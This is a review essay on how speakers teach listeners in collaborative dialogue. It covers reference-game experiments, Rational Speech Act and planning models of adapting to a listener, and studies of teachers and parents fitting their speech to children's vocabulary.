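# Speakers who teach their listeners: pedagogic behaviour in collaborative dialogue, and how models might learn it

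## What it means for a speaker to teach a listener

Pedagogic behaviour in dialogue is speech or action that increases a conversation partner's knowledge, usually while both partners are busy with some other task. It arises when there is a knowledge asymmetry, meaning that one partner knows words or facts that the other doesn't. Psychologists study it in adults and in parents with small children, and computer scientists try to build it into robots and language models.

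In a game from Leung's 2023 University of Chicago dissertation, a toddler sees three animals on a tablet, and a parent sees only a word on a second tablet. The parent has to get the child to tap the matching animal. When the word is "leopard", a parent who doubts that the child knows it can say "the spotted, yellow leopard". The child can find the animal from the colour and spots alone, but also hears the name paired with the animal. If the child remembers the name, the parent can just say "leopard" next time.

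The parent has achieved three things here that are easy to confuse. The first is to be informative, which means choosing words that distinguish the leopard from the other animals on the screen. This depends on what the words mean and which other animals are there, so "the spotted one" works beside a lion and a zebra but not beside a cheetah. The second is to adapt to what this particular listener knows. The same parent might say "leopard" to an older sibling and "the spotted one" to the toddler, and both children would tap the right picture. The third is to teach, which here means leaving the listener with knowledge that lasts beyond the exchange. "The spotted one" helps the toddler find the picture but doesn't teach them the word "leopard".

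Teaching can also happen without adaptation. A speaker who says "the spotted, yellow leopard" to everybody, including zoologists, may still teach the toddler a word. Informativeness, adaptation and teaching therefore each need separate evidence. An experimenter can judge informativeness from the words and the pictures alone, but can detect adaptation only if the speaker talks to listeners who know different things, or to one listener whose knowledge changes. To find out whether the listener learned anything, the experimenter has to test them afterwards.

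### What partners share

To fit words to a listener, a speaker needs some idea of what the two have in common. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, call the mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions of speaker and addressee their common ground. A fact is not mutual knowledge just because both partners happen to know it.

Clark and Marshall make this point in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* with a story about a cinema. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Bob sees the correction and circles it. Ann later finds the paper with his circle on it, but Bob has no way of knowing that she has seen it. Both now know which film is showing, and Ann even knows that Bob knows. But if she asks him whether he has ever seen the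 film showing at the Roxy tonight, he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, because, as far as he knows, that is the film she expects. Clark and Marshall then extend the story one layer at a time (Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows, and so on), and the reference still fails in each version. Strictly, then, mutual knowledge is an endless series of such statements. Nobody could check them all in the few seconds it takes to choose a phrase, so people must rely on shortcuts.

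Clark and Murphy describe where the shortcuts come from. People treat something as shared if everyone in their community knows it, or if they have seen it or talked about it together. After the exchange over the leopard, the parent can count the word as something the two of them have talked about, so the name is worth trying on its own.

Audience design is the practice of fitting an utterance to what the speaker believes the addressee knows. Listeners depend on it too, as Clark and Murphy illustrate with an experiment at Stanford. An experimenter showed students a photograph of President Reagan with his budget director, David Stockman, whom far fewer people would recognise. When he asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", the students answered that it was Reagan. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 thought he meant Reagan. Since "this man" fit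 both men equally well, the students chose between them by working out what the questioner expected them to know.

It is less certain how thoroughly speakers do their half of this work, and *Discourse and Dialogue*, a 2018 handbook chapter by Brennan, Kuhlen and Charoy, describes the debate as ongoing. Even adults sometimes forget that a partner cannot see what they see. Leung sets out competing accounts of such errors. In one, people start from their own point of view and correct it only with effort, so they make mistakes under time pressure. In another, they weigh both points of view from the start. In a third, partners divide the work between them based on earlier exchanges. If taking a partner's point of view does require much effort, then an explanation of everyday teaching that requires a detailed estimate of the listener's knowledge is less plausible to begin with.

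### The reference game

Much of the evidence comes from reference games, such as the leopard game, in which a speaker describes one item so that a listener can pick it from a set. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes a classic version, adapted from a task devised by the psychologists Krauss and Glucksberg. Eight pairs of students took part. The two students in each pair sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the figures in the right order. Each pair did this six times and could talk as much as they liked.

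On the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the description was "the ice skater". Across the pairs, the directors' average fell from 41 words per figure to 8, and from 3.7 speaking turns to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

Elimination could explain only part of any shortening. The last figure in a round needs hardly any description, but that is as true in the sixth round as in the first. Yet directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position in the first round and only 0.4 fewer in the last. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue instead that the partners build each description together. The director presents a phrase, and the matcher accepts it, asks for more or offers another. They move on once both believe that the matcher has understood. In the first round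 only 18% of placements went through with a single description and an "okay", compared with 84% in the last. The partners try to limit their joint work, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call the principle of least collaborative effort. This explains why a director will sometimes offer a phrase he knows is inadequate and leave the matcher to ask for what is missing.

A way of referring to something becomes a convention when two partners settle on it, and either partner can supply it. When one director struggled to describe a figure as somebody carrying something, with a hat upside down, the matcher asked whether he meant the guy pointing to the left. The director used the matcher's description on the next round.

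Neither student in this game was a teacher, because neither began with a name that the other lacked. In the leopard example, the parent knows a word that the toddler doesn't. The two could settle on "the spotty cat", but that name would work with hardly anyone else, whereas "leopard" works with other speakers of English. Either name would satisfy the pressure toward short descriptions that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs measured, so that pressure cannot by itself explain why a speaker teaches the standard word.

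### A speaker who reasons about a listener

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model expresses this sort of reasoning as calculations. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the model in three layers. Here *u* is an utterance and *s* is the state of the world the speaker wants to convey, which in a reference game is the item the speaker means.

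At the bottom is a literal listener, L₀, who takes words at face value:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here P(s) is how likely the listener thought *s* was before anyone spoke, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is true of *s* and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to": the listener rescales the values so that they add up to 1. The speaker, S₁, chooses words by anticipating this listener:

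S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

The part in square brackets is the utility of the utterance. It rises with the chance that the listener arrives at *s* and falls with C(u), the cost of saying *u*. The number α sets how sharply the speaker prefers the better option. At zero the choice is random, and as α grows the speaker comes close to always picking the best. Finally, a pragmatic listener, L₁, interprets the words by asking what would have led such a speaker to choose them:

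L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

Scontras and colleagues illustrate the last step with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker limited to one word. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue shape a probability of 50%. A pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", and raises the probability of the blue square to 60% (with α at 1 and no word penalised more than another).

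They also show that the speaker's rule can be split into preferences for true, informative and economical utterances, which is close to what the philosopher Paul Grice asked of cooperative speakers in 1975. The pragmatic listener's extra inference is reliable only if the speaker chose the words with the listener's inferences in mind. A literal speaker does not do this, and may have said "blue" for no particular reason. A robot faces the same difficulty when it must decide whether its user is acting literally or trying to teach it.

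So far, everyone has known what all the words mean. Now suppose there are two pictures, one of a leopard, and the speaker is unsure whether the listener knows the name. The listener knows it with probability *q* and otherwise guesses, which succeeds half the time, so the name works with probability (1 + *q*)/2. A description works 95% of the time. The name has a cost of 0.1 and the description has a cost of 0.4. With α = 4 and natural logarithms, the speaker chooses as follows.

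| | Listener probably knows the name (q = 0.9) | Listener probably does not (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the name succeeds | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Utility of the name | log 0.95 − 0.1 = −0.15 | log 0.55 − 0.1 = −0.70 |
| Utility of the description | log 0.95 − 0.4 = −0.45 | log 0.95 − 0.4 = −0.45 |
| How often the speaker uses the name | 77% | 27% |

The 77% comes from multiplying each utility by 4 and taking the exponential. This gives the name a weight of about 0.55 and the description about 0.16, and 0.55 is 77% of the total. The speaker is indifferent between the two when *q* is about 0.41. The single number *q* is a simple learner model, an estimate of what the listener knows that the speaker uses to predict the listener's response.

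This speaker adapts but has no reason to teach. Suppose it can also give the name and the description together, as the parent did, at a combined cost of 0.5. With a listener who probably does not know the name, adding it to the description raises the chance of success only from 95% to 95.5%, and the utility falls from −0.45 to −0.55. The name would make up for its cost in the next exchange, when *q* is higher and "leopard" alone is likely to succeed, but a speaker planning for one exchange ignores that benefit. The speaker would have a reason to teach only if later exchanges counted or if it cared about what the listener learns.

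When a speaker and partner will talk again, choosing words becomes a planning problem in which the speaker cannot see the partner's vocabulary. The standard mathematical model for problems with hidden information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Here, the planner assigns a probability to each vocabulary the partner might have, picks the action with the best expected value now and later, observes what happens and revises the probabilities. Morris and Yurovsky (2019), in *Pressure to communicate across knowledge asymmetries leads to pedagogically supportive language input*, built a model speaker that plans this way, and teaching can be worthwhile for it.

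Reinforcement learning is another way to produce behaviour. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. Nobody has to write the plan in advance, and the program may end up teaching its partner if doing so raises the reward.

### Why a speaker might teach

Teaching may be a by-product of wanting the partner to understand. Morris and Yurovsky point out that teaching takes more effort at the time and benefits the speaker only by making later communication easier. "There is no pedagogical goal," they write of their model, whose speakers are selfish and aim only to communicate successfully. They propose that caregivers, similarly, mostly want to talk with a child about the world in front of them and have no particular interest in teaching language. If so, speakers should teach less as a conversation nears its end,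 and not at all where the name takes no less effort to say than the description.

A rival explanation is that the speaker wants the listener to know something and uses a learner model to choose words that will teach it. Such a pedagogic speaker should teach even in a last exchange with a stranger, when the speaker has nothing to gain. In most conversations, though, the speaker does have something to gain, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. For example, a parent who teaches "leopard" for the child's sake and a parent who merely wants an easier time at the zoo will say much the same thing.

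Speakers may also follow rules of thumb that require no learner model. They might use simple words with small children, and say more whenever a listener hesitates. In the first round of the tangram recordings, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found at least one request for more description in 36% of placements, and a matcher could make such a request with just a drawn-out "uh". A director who answers each hesitation with another detail doesn't need to estimate what the matcher knows, because the matcher reveals it. But this rule should fail with a listener who nods politely and has understood nothing.

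Whether teaching needs an aim and whether it needs a model of the learner are thus separate questions. Morris and Yurovsky's speaker does not have teaching as a goal, but it keeps an estimate of its partner's vocabulary and uses it to plan. An experiment that finds speakers tracking what an individual listener knows therefore counts against the view that they follow rules of thumb, but it doesn't show whether they meant to teach. Cases where the speaker will never need the listener to know the word again are a better test of that intention.

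## Experts and novices describing New York landmarks

In *References in conversation between experts and novices* (1987), Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark studied what happens when one partner knows more than the other. Their experts were familiar with New York City and their novices were not. In a task like the tangram game, a director and a matcher had to put pictures of New York landmarks in the same order by talking about them, over several rounds with the same pictures. Some pairs had two experts, some had two novices, and some had one of each, in which case either could be the director.

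Unlike tangrams, landmarks already have names. A director can say "the Chrysler Building" or, for a matcher who couldn't pick it out by name, "the skyscraper with the shiny pointed top". As with the leopard, the choice suggests what the director thinks the matcher knows. An expert can also teach a novice the name.

Isaacs and Clark found that partners judged each other's expertise almost immediately and adjusted their use of names and descriptions to suit. They divide this into three processes: assessing, supplying and acquiring expertise.

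### Assessing, supplying and acquiring

Partners can assess each other's knowledge of New York without asking about it, because every reference is evidence of what they know. A director who says "the Chrysler Building" shows that she knows the name, and a matcher who answers "okay" suggests that he knows it too. If he asks which one that is, she can expect him not to know the next name either, since people who know one New York landmark tend to know others. Clark and Murphy counted membership of a community as a shortcut to common ground, but here the partners have to work out from each other's words who belongs to the community of people who know New York.

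Using a landmark's name is good evidence of expertise, because a novice cannot produce a name he has never learned. Describing the landmark is only weak evidence that the speaker is a novice, however, since an expert can easily describe a building whose name she knows, perhaps for her partner's benefit.

Once an expert has decided that her partner is a novice, she can adapt without teaching by describing what is in the pictures instead of using the landmarks' names. Isaacs and Clark's experts also supplied the names their partners lacked. An expert director can do this by giving the name along with a description, much as the parent did with the leopard, and an expert matcher can do it by answering a novice's description with the building's name.

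Novices acquired the knowledge that experts supplied, and this made their references more efficient. Efficiency alone would be poor evidence of learning, because pairs describing tangrams also became more efficient without an expert. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation*, list the landmark study among several in which partners became more efficient as they returned to the same items. A falling word count can also mean that partners are putting in less effort, according to the systematic review *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*. A novice's use of a proper name he didn't know at the start is much better evidence, because practice alone would not have taught him the name, though using it in the next round doesn't show that he will remember it a week later.

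The landmark task shows knowledge passing from one partner to the other during ordinary cooperation. The experts may have supplied names to teach their partners, or just to save words in later rounds, as Morris and Yurovsky's selfish speaker could.

### Teachers and students in a British school

People who teach for a living might do more than the task requires. In *Audience design in collaborative dialogue between teachers and students*, Turner and Knutsen (2021) tested teachers at a large secondary school in England with the tangram game. The teachers had taught for almost 14 years on average. Ten directed students aged 11 to 12 (Year 7), ten directed students aged 16 to 17 (Year 12) and ten directed other teachers. The partners sat facing away from each other and arranged the same 12 figures six times.

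The two age groups matter because children are still learning to do their part in a conversation. Earlier research that Turner and Knutsen review suggests that 14-year-olds reach mutual understanding almost as efficiently as adults, while younger children find it harder. A teacher who takes this into account should do more to establish understanding with an 11-year-old than with a 17-year-old.

Averaged over the six rounds, teachers used nearly 10 more words per picture with the youngest students (Year 7, about age 11) than with other teachers. The coefficients of Turner and Knutsen's statistical model imply a difference of about 21 words per picture in the first round and none by the sixth. Turner and Knutsen had expected descriptions to shorten more slowly with the youngest students, but the descriptions shortened about twice as fast. The teachers seem to have put in the extra effort in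 the early rounds.

With Year 12 students, the teachers used about three more words per picture than with colleagues, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Turner and Knutsen conclude that teachers recognise how much better older teenagers have become at collaborating. That is plausible, but the difference between the two student groups was not statistically significant either. Ten pairs in each condition are too few to tell whether the teachers' descriptions for older students were closer in length to those for colleagues or for younger students.

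The teachers also encouraged the youngest students to describe pictures themselves. They were less likely to introduce a description with these students than with colleagues, especially in later rounds. In one first-round exchange, a teacher asked what the student's final picture looked like. The student said it looked kind of like a bird, and the teacher checked that it had one foot and said "good".

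By that point there was presumably only one card left and one place to put it. Some pairs in the experiment didn't discuss the last picture at all. The teacher's question may have been a sensible check for an earlier mistake, but it also resembles the way teachers ask students for an answer and then approve it. If it was a habit from the job, it is a small sign that the teacher was trying to do more than finish the task with little effort.

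However, Turner and Knutsen had no comparison group of adults who weren't teachers, so it is hard to attribute any of this to the profession. Adults in other jobs might also talk more to an 11-year-old, and parents certainly adjust to their children. There was also no standard name for the students to learn. The experiment is good evidence that teachers adapt to the youngest students, but it can't show whether they would teach them more than other adults would.

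The teachers may not have needed to know much about the individual student. Nearly all of the Year 7 pairs were strangers. Year 7 students at the school wear a uniform and Year 12 students don't, and Turner and Knutsen acknowledge that this may have made the age difference more obvious. A teacher who recognises only that the student is younger has enough information to describe the first few pictures, and can learn the rest from the student's answers.

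### The case for self-centred speakers

The psychologists Boaz Keysar, William Horton and their colleagues have argued that people take their partner's point of view much less readily than such results suggest. In their account, a speaker starts with whatever comes to mind most easily, usually her own perspective. She then adjusts toward her partner's if she notices a problem and has the time and attention to fix it. She stops adjusting once the result seems good enough, so some bias toward her own perspective usually remains.

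In an influential 1996 experiment, Horton and Keysar had speakers describe figures to a listener who couldn't always see the other figures on the speaker's screen. A speaker looking at a small circle and a large one, for example, might say "the small circle", though "small" means little to someone who sees only one. When speakers could take their time, they used such comparisons less often if the listener couldn't see the other figure. When they had to speak quickly, this difference disappeared. Speakers seemed to consider the listener's view only as a late correction, which they skipped when they were in a hurry.

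People become more egocentric when they have something else to keep in mind, and working memory also affects how egocentric they are. Listeners make egocentric errors too. In experiments by Keysar and colleagues, a director who couldn't see into some compartments of a grid told a matcher which objects to move. Matchers sometimes reached for an object the director couldn't have meant, because she didn't know it was there.

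This account poses a serious challenge when applied to New York. An expert might give no thought to what her partner knows and say "the Chrysler Building" simply because that is the building's name. When the novice asks which one it is, she adds that it has a shiny pointed top, which gives the novice a chance to acquire the name. After this happens two or three times, she starts adding the description without waiting for the question. A transcript would show assessing, supplying and acquiring, even though she only ever responded to trouble. On this account, an expert can teach because she is self-centred, since a more considerate speaker might have avoided the unfamiliar name.

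The teachers' extra words can be interpreted the same way. Turner and Knutsen counted everything the director said to the matcher during a round, including answers to questions, so a long first round could mean that teachers anticipated difficulties or that they spent more time resolving them. To answer the objection, an experimenter has to show that speakers adjust before anything has gone wrong.

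### Dividing the work of perspective-taking

In *The division of labor in communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) accept that taking another person's perspective takes effort, but they doubt that people simply fail at it. Because partners share a goal, how much effort each should make depends on how much the other is likely to make. A speaker can be brief if she trusts the listener to remember what she can't see, and a listener can make less effort if he trusts the speaker to be thorough.

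Turner and Knutsen describe an earlier experiment by Michael Schober in which people with good spatial abilities talked with less able partners about where objects were. The more able people tended to use their partner's point of view, both when speaking and when listening, which made the task harder for themselves and easier for the partner. This is roughly what one would hope an expert would do with a novice.

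Hawkins and colleagues express the idea with a version of the Rational Speech Act model. Their speaker can see some objects and knows that curtains may hide others that only the listener can see. A purely egocentric speaker ignores the curtains and values an utterance *u* by how well it picks out the target *o* among the visible objects, C:

U_ego(u) = log L₀(o | u, C) − cost(u)

A speaker who takes full account of the curtains considers each object *h* that might be behind them, weighted by its probability:

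U_asym(u) = Σ P(h) · log L₀(o | u, C + h) − cost(u)

Real speakers may be somewhere in between, so the model mixes the two with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

U_mix(u) = w · U_asym(u) + (1 − w) · U_ego(u)

Curtains should matter because a hidden object may also fit the speaker's description. Suppose the target is the only star the speaker can see, and a curtain hides one other object from the speaker. Objects come in four shapes, four textures and four colours, and the hidden one is equally likely to be any of the 64 kinds. Suppose also that the listener forgets that the speaker can't see the hidden object, and picks at random if both objects fit. The hidden object is a star one time in four, so "the star" succeeds 87.5% of the time. Adding the texture raises this to about 97%, and adding the colour as well raises it to about 99%. For a listener who never picked a hidden object, "the star"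 would always be enough, so the extra words help only when the listener might forget what the speaker can't see.

Earlier researchers had fitted a weight like *w* to their data without modelling why people should use one value rather than another. Hawkins and colleagues derive it from a trade-off between success and effort. Their speaker picks the weight that maximises the chance of success minus β·*w*, where β is how much effort perspective-taking requires, and their listener chooses a weight in the same way. If perspective-taking requires no effort, both should do as much of it as possible. At β = 0.1, the best weight is 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener.

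Another detail of the simulation explains the speaker's figure. As the weight rises, the speaker switches from "the square" to "the blue square" at 0.235, and to "the blue checked square" at 0.325. A weight of 0.33 is just enough to produce the full description, and further effort would gain nothing. A speaker can behave very considerately while giving her partner's perspective only a third of the weight.

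### What speakers did about the curtains

Hawkins and colleagues then tested whether people say more when something might be hidden from them. They recruited 102 pairs online and analysed 83 complete games. In each of 24 trials, the speaker and listener saw a three-by-three grid with a few objects in it, and the speaker typed a message to get the listener to click on the target. On half of the trials, curtains hid two cells from the speaker but not from the listener. Separately, on half of the trials, the speaker could see another object with the same shape as the target, so naming the shape alone wouldn't identify the target.

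When there were no curtains, speakers showed ordinary informativeness: their messages were 0.56 words longer on average if a second object had the same shape as the target. But even when the target's shape was unique among the visible objects, speakers used 1.25 more words if there were curtains. They nearly always mentioned the shape with or without curtains, but with curtains they were more likely to add the colour and much more likely to add the texture.

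An egocentric speaker would have no reason to do this. Curtains leave fewer objects in her own view, so she should say less, if anything. Speakers also do not seem to have been reacting to failures, since listeners chose the wrong object on only 2.5% of trials. The hidden objects never had the same shape as the target, so "the star" would always have been safe in these trials. Speakers had not been told this, and they were guarding against a confusion that the experiment's design ruled out.

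Defenders of the egocentric account can still argue that typing gave speakers time to correct themselves. Someone could think "star", notice the curtains and add "blue" before pressing send. Horton and Keysar also found that speakers took account of their listeners when they weren't in a hurry. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that speakers adjust only after a problem arises, but it doesn't rule out that they begin with their own view and correct it before sending the message.

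In their second experiment, Hawkins and colleagues re-examined the listeners' errors by repeating a 2003 study by Keysar and colleagues, in which the director was a confederate of the experimenters who read from a script. They also added directors who could choose their own words. The scripted instructions were less informative than a listener would expect from someone who knew that some compartments were hidden from her. Listeners also made fewer errors as the game went on, as would be expected if they were learning not to rely on the director to be informative enough, though some of that improvement could be practice. Even so, the original errors now look less like an inability to take another person's perspective and more like the result of reasonably expecting a helpful speaker when the script was unhelpful.

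### How detailed an estimate?

Speakers can adjust in advance to what a partner may not share with them, but it is less clear what they have to keep in mind to do so. In the curtain experiment, the gap between the partners is visible, and a habit of saying more whenever there is a curtain would produce the same messages. The teachers could use a school uniform as a cue. Isaacs and Clark's experts had to learn about their partners from the conversation, but a single judgement about whether the partner knew New York could account for much of how they adjusted. An expert with a more detailed learner model would realise that her partner recognises the Statue of Liberty but not the Chrysler Building, and would explain only the second.

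*What's in a Name?* provides some evidence for the detailed kind. In this study, experts had to judge which names a partner knew. Their first judgements on the second day were more accurate if they had the same partner than if they had a new one. Their judgements also improved as they heard how the partner referred to things, even though partners didn't always use the names they knew. The experts' own choice of names followed these revised beliefs, which are close to an explicit learner model. But the study used only two experts, and repeatedly asking them what their partner knew may have made them track it more carefully than they otherwise would have.

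Ordinary memory could also explain some of this behaviour. Horton and Richard Gerrig propose that people associate a partner with the things they have talked about, so that the partner's presence brings shared information to mind without deliberate search. An expert might avoid "the Chrysler Building" with a particular novice just because she associates him with the last time the name failed. The evidence for this is unsettled, and *The Influence of Partner-Specific Memory Associations on Picture Naming* reports a failure to replicate one of Horton's experiments. Such associations also need a shared history, so they could help an expert in the third round with the same novice, but they can't explain why a speaker adds words because of an object she has never seen.

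## Parents naming animals for their toddlers

By the time a child is two, a parent has heard most of the words the child can say, so if any speakers keep a word-by-word estimate of what their partner knows, parents should. Leung, Tunkel and Yurovsky (2021) tested whether they do in *Parents Fine-Tune Their Speech to Children's Vocabulary Knowledge*, in which 41 parents played the leopard game with their toddlers, aged 24 to 29 months.

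The game had 18 animals. American children usually learn half of them (such as cat and cow) before they turn two and the other half (such as peacock and leopard) later. Each animal was the target twice, for 36 trials. The three animals on the screen always came from the same half, so a child could not find the peacock just by ruling out a cat and a dog.

Before the session, parents went through an online list of 85 words, including nearly all the animals, and marked the ones their child knew. They marked 94% of the early animals and 33% of the late ones. The experiment depends on parents' differing answers about the late animals. For example, some parents thought their toddler knew "peacock" and others didn't, so the researchers could compare how the two groups talked about the same bird.

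The study measured informativeness by counting the words a parent said about the animal before the child tapped. Leung (2023), who gives the full results in *Learning to Talk*, calls this measure imperfect. "Can you find the leopard for me?" is longer than "the spotty one" but doesn't help a child who doesn't know the word "leopard".

### What the parents adjusted to

Parents said more about animals that fewer of the children knew, and more still if they thought their own child didn't know the animal. This second effect has a coefficient of 0.25 on a logarithmic scale, which implies about 28% more words. A cue like a school uniform can't explain it, because the effect is specific to one child and one word. Parents did not say more to children with smaller vocabularies overall.

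The word count runs until the child taps, so, as in the study of teachers, it may include words that parents added only after seeing the child hesitate. Each animal's second appearance provides better evidence. When a parent had marked an animal as known and the child then tapped the wrong picture, the parent's next description of that animal was longer, by about 16% according to the model's coefficients. Otherwise, descriptions tended to get shorter the second time, even after a wrong tap if the parent had already thought the child didn't know the animal. Parents therefore seem to have reacted to mistakes that contradicted their beliefs, rather than saying more after every mistake, although those who had already given a long description also had less room to add to it.

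If a child correctly tapped an animal that the parent had marked as unknown, however, the parent didn't start treating it as known. Leung attributes this to the parent's own help, which made the success hard to interpret. If the parent had said "spotted leopard", a correct tap might mean that the child knew "leopard" or only "spotted".

The evidence consists of one yes-or-no answer per animal and an average difference in word counts, which is too little to support Kish's (2021) statement, in a university news article, that parents have "extremely precise models" of their children's language knowledge. Parents' reports can also be wrong. Weaver and Saffran (2025) tested 52 children aged 18 to 20 months on eight common words and found that caregivers' reports did not, overall, predict where the children looked when they heard a word, though the reports did better when caregivers were confident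 in them. Parents' beliefs had some basis in the animal game, where children tapped correctly on 75% of trials with animals their parents had marked as known and on 55% with the others (guessing would give 33%). But the experiment shows that parents adapt to what they believe the child knows, which may differ from what the child actually knows.

### Teaching, or just getting the right tap

Parents said the animal's name on about 94% of trials, and no less often when they thought the child didn't know the animal. For those animals, they adjusted the description around the name, using more adjectives, comparisons ("like a cat") and general names ("bird" for a peacock).

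Parents who cared only about the current trial might still have said a name their child didn't know, because saying it took almost no extra effort. The name was on the screen in front of them, and English needs some noun after the adjective anyway, so "the spotted leopard" is no longer than "the spotted one". Leung allows that parents may have said the name to teach it, but thinks an explicit goal to teach is unlikely.

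An earlier report on 40 parent-child pairs, *Parents Calibrate Speech to Their Children's Vocabulary Knowledge* (Leung, Tunkel and Yurovsky, 2019), contains a more direct clue. After the child tapped a picture, a parent who wanted to teach could still have said something about an unfamiliar animal. The report found that parents said no more after the tap about unknown animals than about known ones, which fits the idea that they only wanted the child to find the picture. But the test of whether the gap between known and unknown animals shrank after the tap gave a p-value of 0.107, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The tap also ended the trial, so parents had little time to teach. The report concludes that the data can't separate teaching from wanting to be understood.

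It is also uncertain how much the longer descriptions helped even with the tapping. Both the 2019 report and the dissertation state that longer descriptions went with more correct taps for unknown animals. But in the 2019 report's published model, the coefficient for length is −1.34 and the adjustment to it for unknown animals is +1.39, so length made almost no difference for those animals. For animals that parents thought the child knew, longer descriptions went with more mistakes, perhaps because parents kept talking when the child was stuck. The extra words may have helped just enough to offset the greater difficulty of the trials with unknown animals, but the model doesn't show that they raised accuracy.

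### Pointing and naming at home

Parents in a laboratory game have an unusually clear reason to make themselves understood. Morris and Yurovsky looked for a similar adjustment in everyday life, using recordings of 10 Chicago families. Researchers had visited each home every four months, from when the child was 14 months old until 34 months, and recorded for 90 minutes without giving the family any instructions. A coder noted each time a parent referred to an object by naming it, pointing at it, or doing both at once.

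Pointing while naming takes more effort than naming alone, but it shows a child which object the word refers to. Parents combined the two less often as their children got older (a coefficient of about −0.04 per month) and for objects that came up often across the recordings (about −0.13 per unit of log frequency), and both effects were highly significant. If the regression was logistic, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, the odds of a parent combining the two when the child was 34 months old were a little under half those at 14 months.

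One would expect this pattern if parents give more support when the child is less likely to know the word. But age and frequency are only proxies for what a child knows, and the analysis does not measure any individual child's vocabulary. A parent who simply pointed less as the child grew, and more at unusual things, would produce the same result. Rare objects may also be harder to spot in a room full of toys, even if the child knows their names. Morris and Yurovsky acknowledge that the pressure to communicate is difficult to isolate in recordings like these, and they went on to create it in an experiment with adults.

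### Shorter sentences before a first word

In Antwerp, Odijk and Gillis (2020) followed individual words in the speech of 30 Dutch-speaking families (*Fine lexical tuning in infant directed speech to typically developing children*). Researchers recorded each family monthly while the child was between 6 and 24 months old, and transcribed 20 minutes of each recording. The transcripts contained 5,375 first uses of a word by a child. For each of these words, Odijk and Gillis went back through the parent's speech and calculated, for each month, the average length of the utterances that contained it.

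These utterances got shorter as the child's first use of the word approached, then lengthened again afterwards, though not to their original length. In the month of the first use, they averaged about four words for a child with a vocabulary of around 100 words. Parents of children with larger vocabularies used somewhat longer utterances at that point.

Parents in the animal game also used more words when the child was further from knowing the word, but length measures different things in the two studies. The extra words in the game described an animal so that the child could find it, while a longer utterance in free play is often just a more complicated sentence. Parents in Antwerp went back to longer sentences once the child could say the word, whereas parents in the game used the fewest words when they thought their child knew the word.

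The finding is a correlation in time, and it has several possible explanations. Short utterances may help children learn words. Odijk and Gillis cite earlier studies suggesting that infants are more likely to pick up words they often hear in isolation. Or parents may notice that the child understands a word, which usually happens well before the child says it, and start using it in simpler sentences. A game of naming things could also produce both the parent's short utterances and the child's first attempt at the word. The monthly recordings can't establish the order of events, because a child may have been saying a word for weeks before a recording captured it.

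A follow-up by the same researchers, *Tailoring the Input to Children's Needs* (2021), makes it less likely that parents were just responding to the child's age. It added 10 deaf children with cochlear implants, who mostly learned words at a later age than the hearing children. Their parents' utterances also got shorter as the child came closer to first using each word, and were shorter overall than those of the hearing children's parents.

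### Whether the child learns more

None of these studies shows that a child learns more because a parent adjusts. The animal game did not test whether the children had learned any new names. *Caregivers fine-tune their speech to support children's word learning* (Diprossimo and Cain, 2025) tested this with 78 parents and their 4- and 5-year-olds in north-west England.

Each pair read two storybooks, one on paper and one on a tablet. The books contained eight real words that most children of that age wouldn't know well, including "okapi", "myna", "chisel" and "valve". Parents first reported which of these words their child knew. The researchers then counted how often a parent repeated one of the eight words outside the story's text, explained it or asked a question about it. They also noted whether the parent pointed at the picture or acted out the word's meaning.

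Parents gave about 17% less of this spoken help for words they thought their child knew. Their gestures didn't differ reliably between known and unknown words. Pointing in the Chicago homes did differ with familiarity, which was measured there by frequency. As in the animal game, the child's overall vocabulary made no difference to how much spoken help the parent gave.

This adjustment is harder to explain as an attempt to be understood, because the child didn't have to pick anything out. A parent could have read the whole story without explaining what an okapi is. Explaining it anyway suggests some wish to teach, although a child who knows what an okapi is will also follow the story better. The parents had also just answered questions about the target words, which may have drawn their attention to those words.

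Five minutes after the reading, the children took three tests.

| Test | Average result | Did spoken help matter more for words thought unknown? |
|---|---|---|
| Name a new picture of the thing | 27% correct | No (p = 0.597) |
| Explain the word to a stuffed animal | 0.88 pieces of correct information per word | Yes (p = 0.024) |
| Find the thing among four pictures | 74% correct | No (p = 0.484) |

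Children gave fuller definitions of unfamiliar words when their parents had said more about them, but extra talk about familiar words made no such difference. Diprossimo and Cain suggest that definitions reveal partial knowledge that the other tests miss. This is reasonable, since a child can learn that an okapi has stripy legs without remembering its name. But one positive result out of three, at p = 0.024, is modest support.

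Even this result is a correlation between what parents chose to say and what children could explain. Parents may say more to a child who is interested and asks questions, and that child might have learned more anyway. The result also doesn't show that adjusting itself helps, because a parent who explained every word at length, familiar or not, would have given just as much help with the unfamiliar ones. Diprossimo and Cain also found that children defined unknown words better if their parents favoured those words more strongly (a correlation of 0.32), but the ratio that measures this favouring also rises when a parent says more about unknown words. To separate the effect of adjusting from the effect of saying more, an experimenter would have to control the total amount of help and vary only which words it went to.

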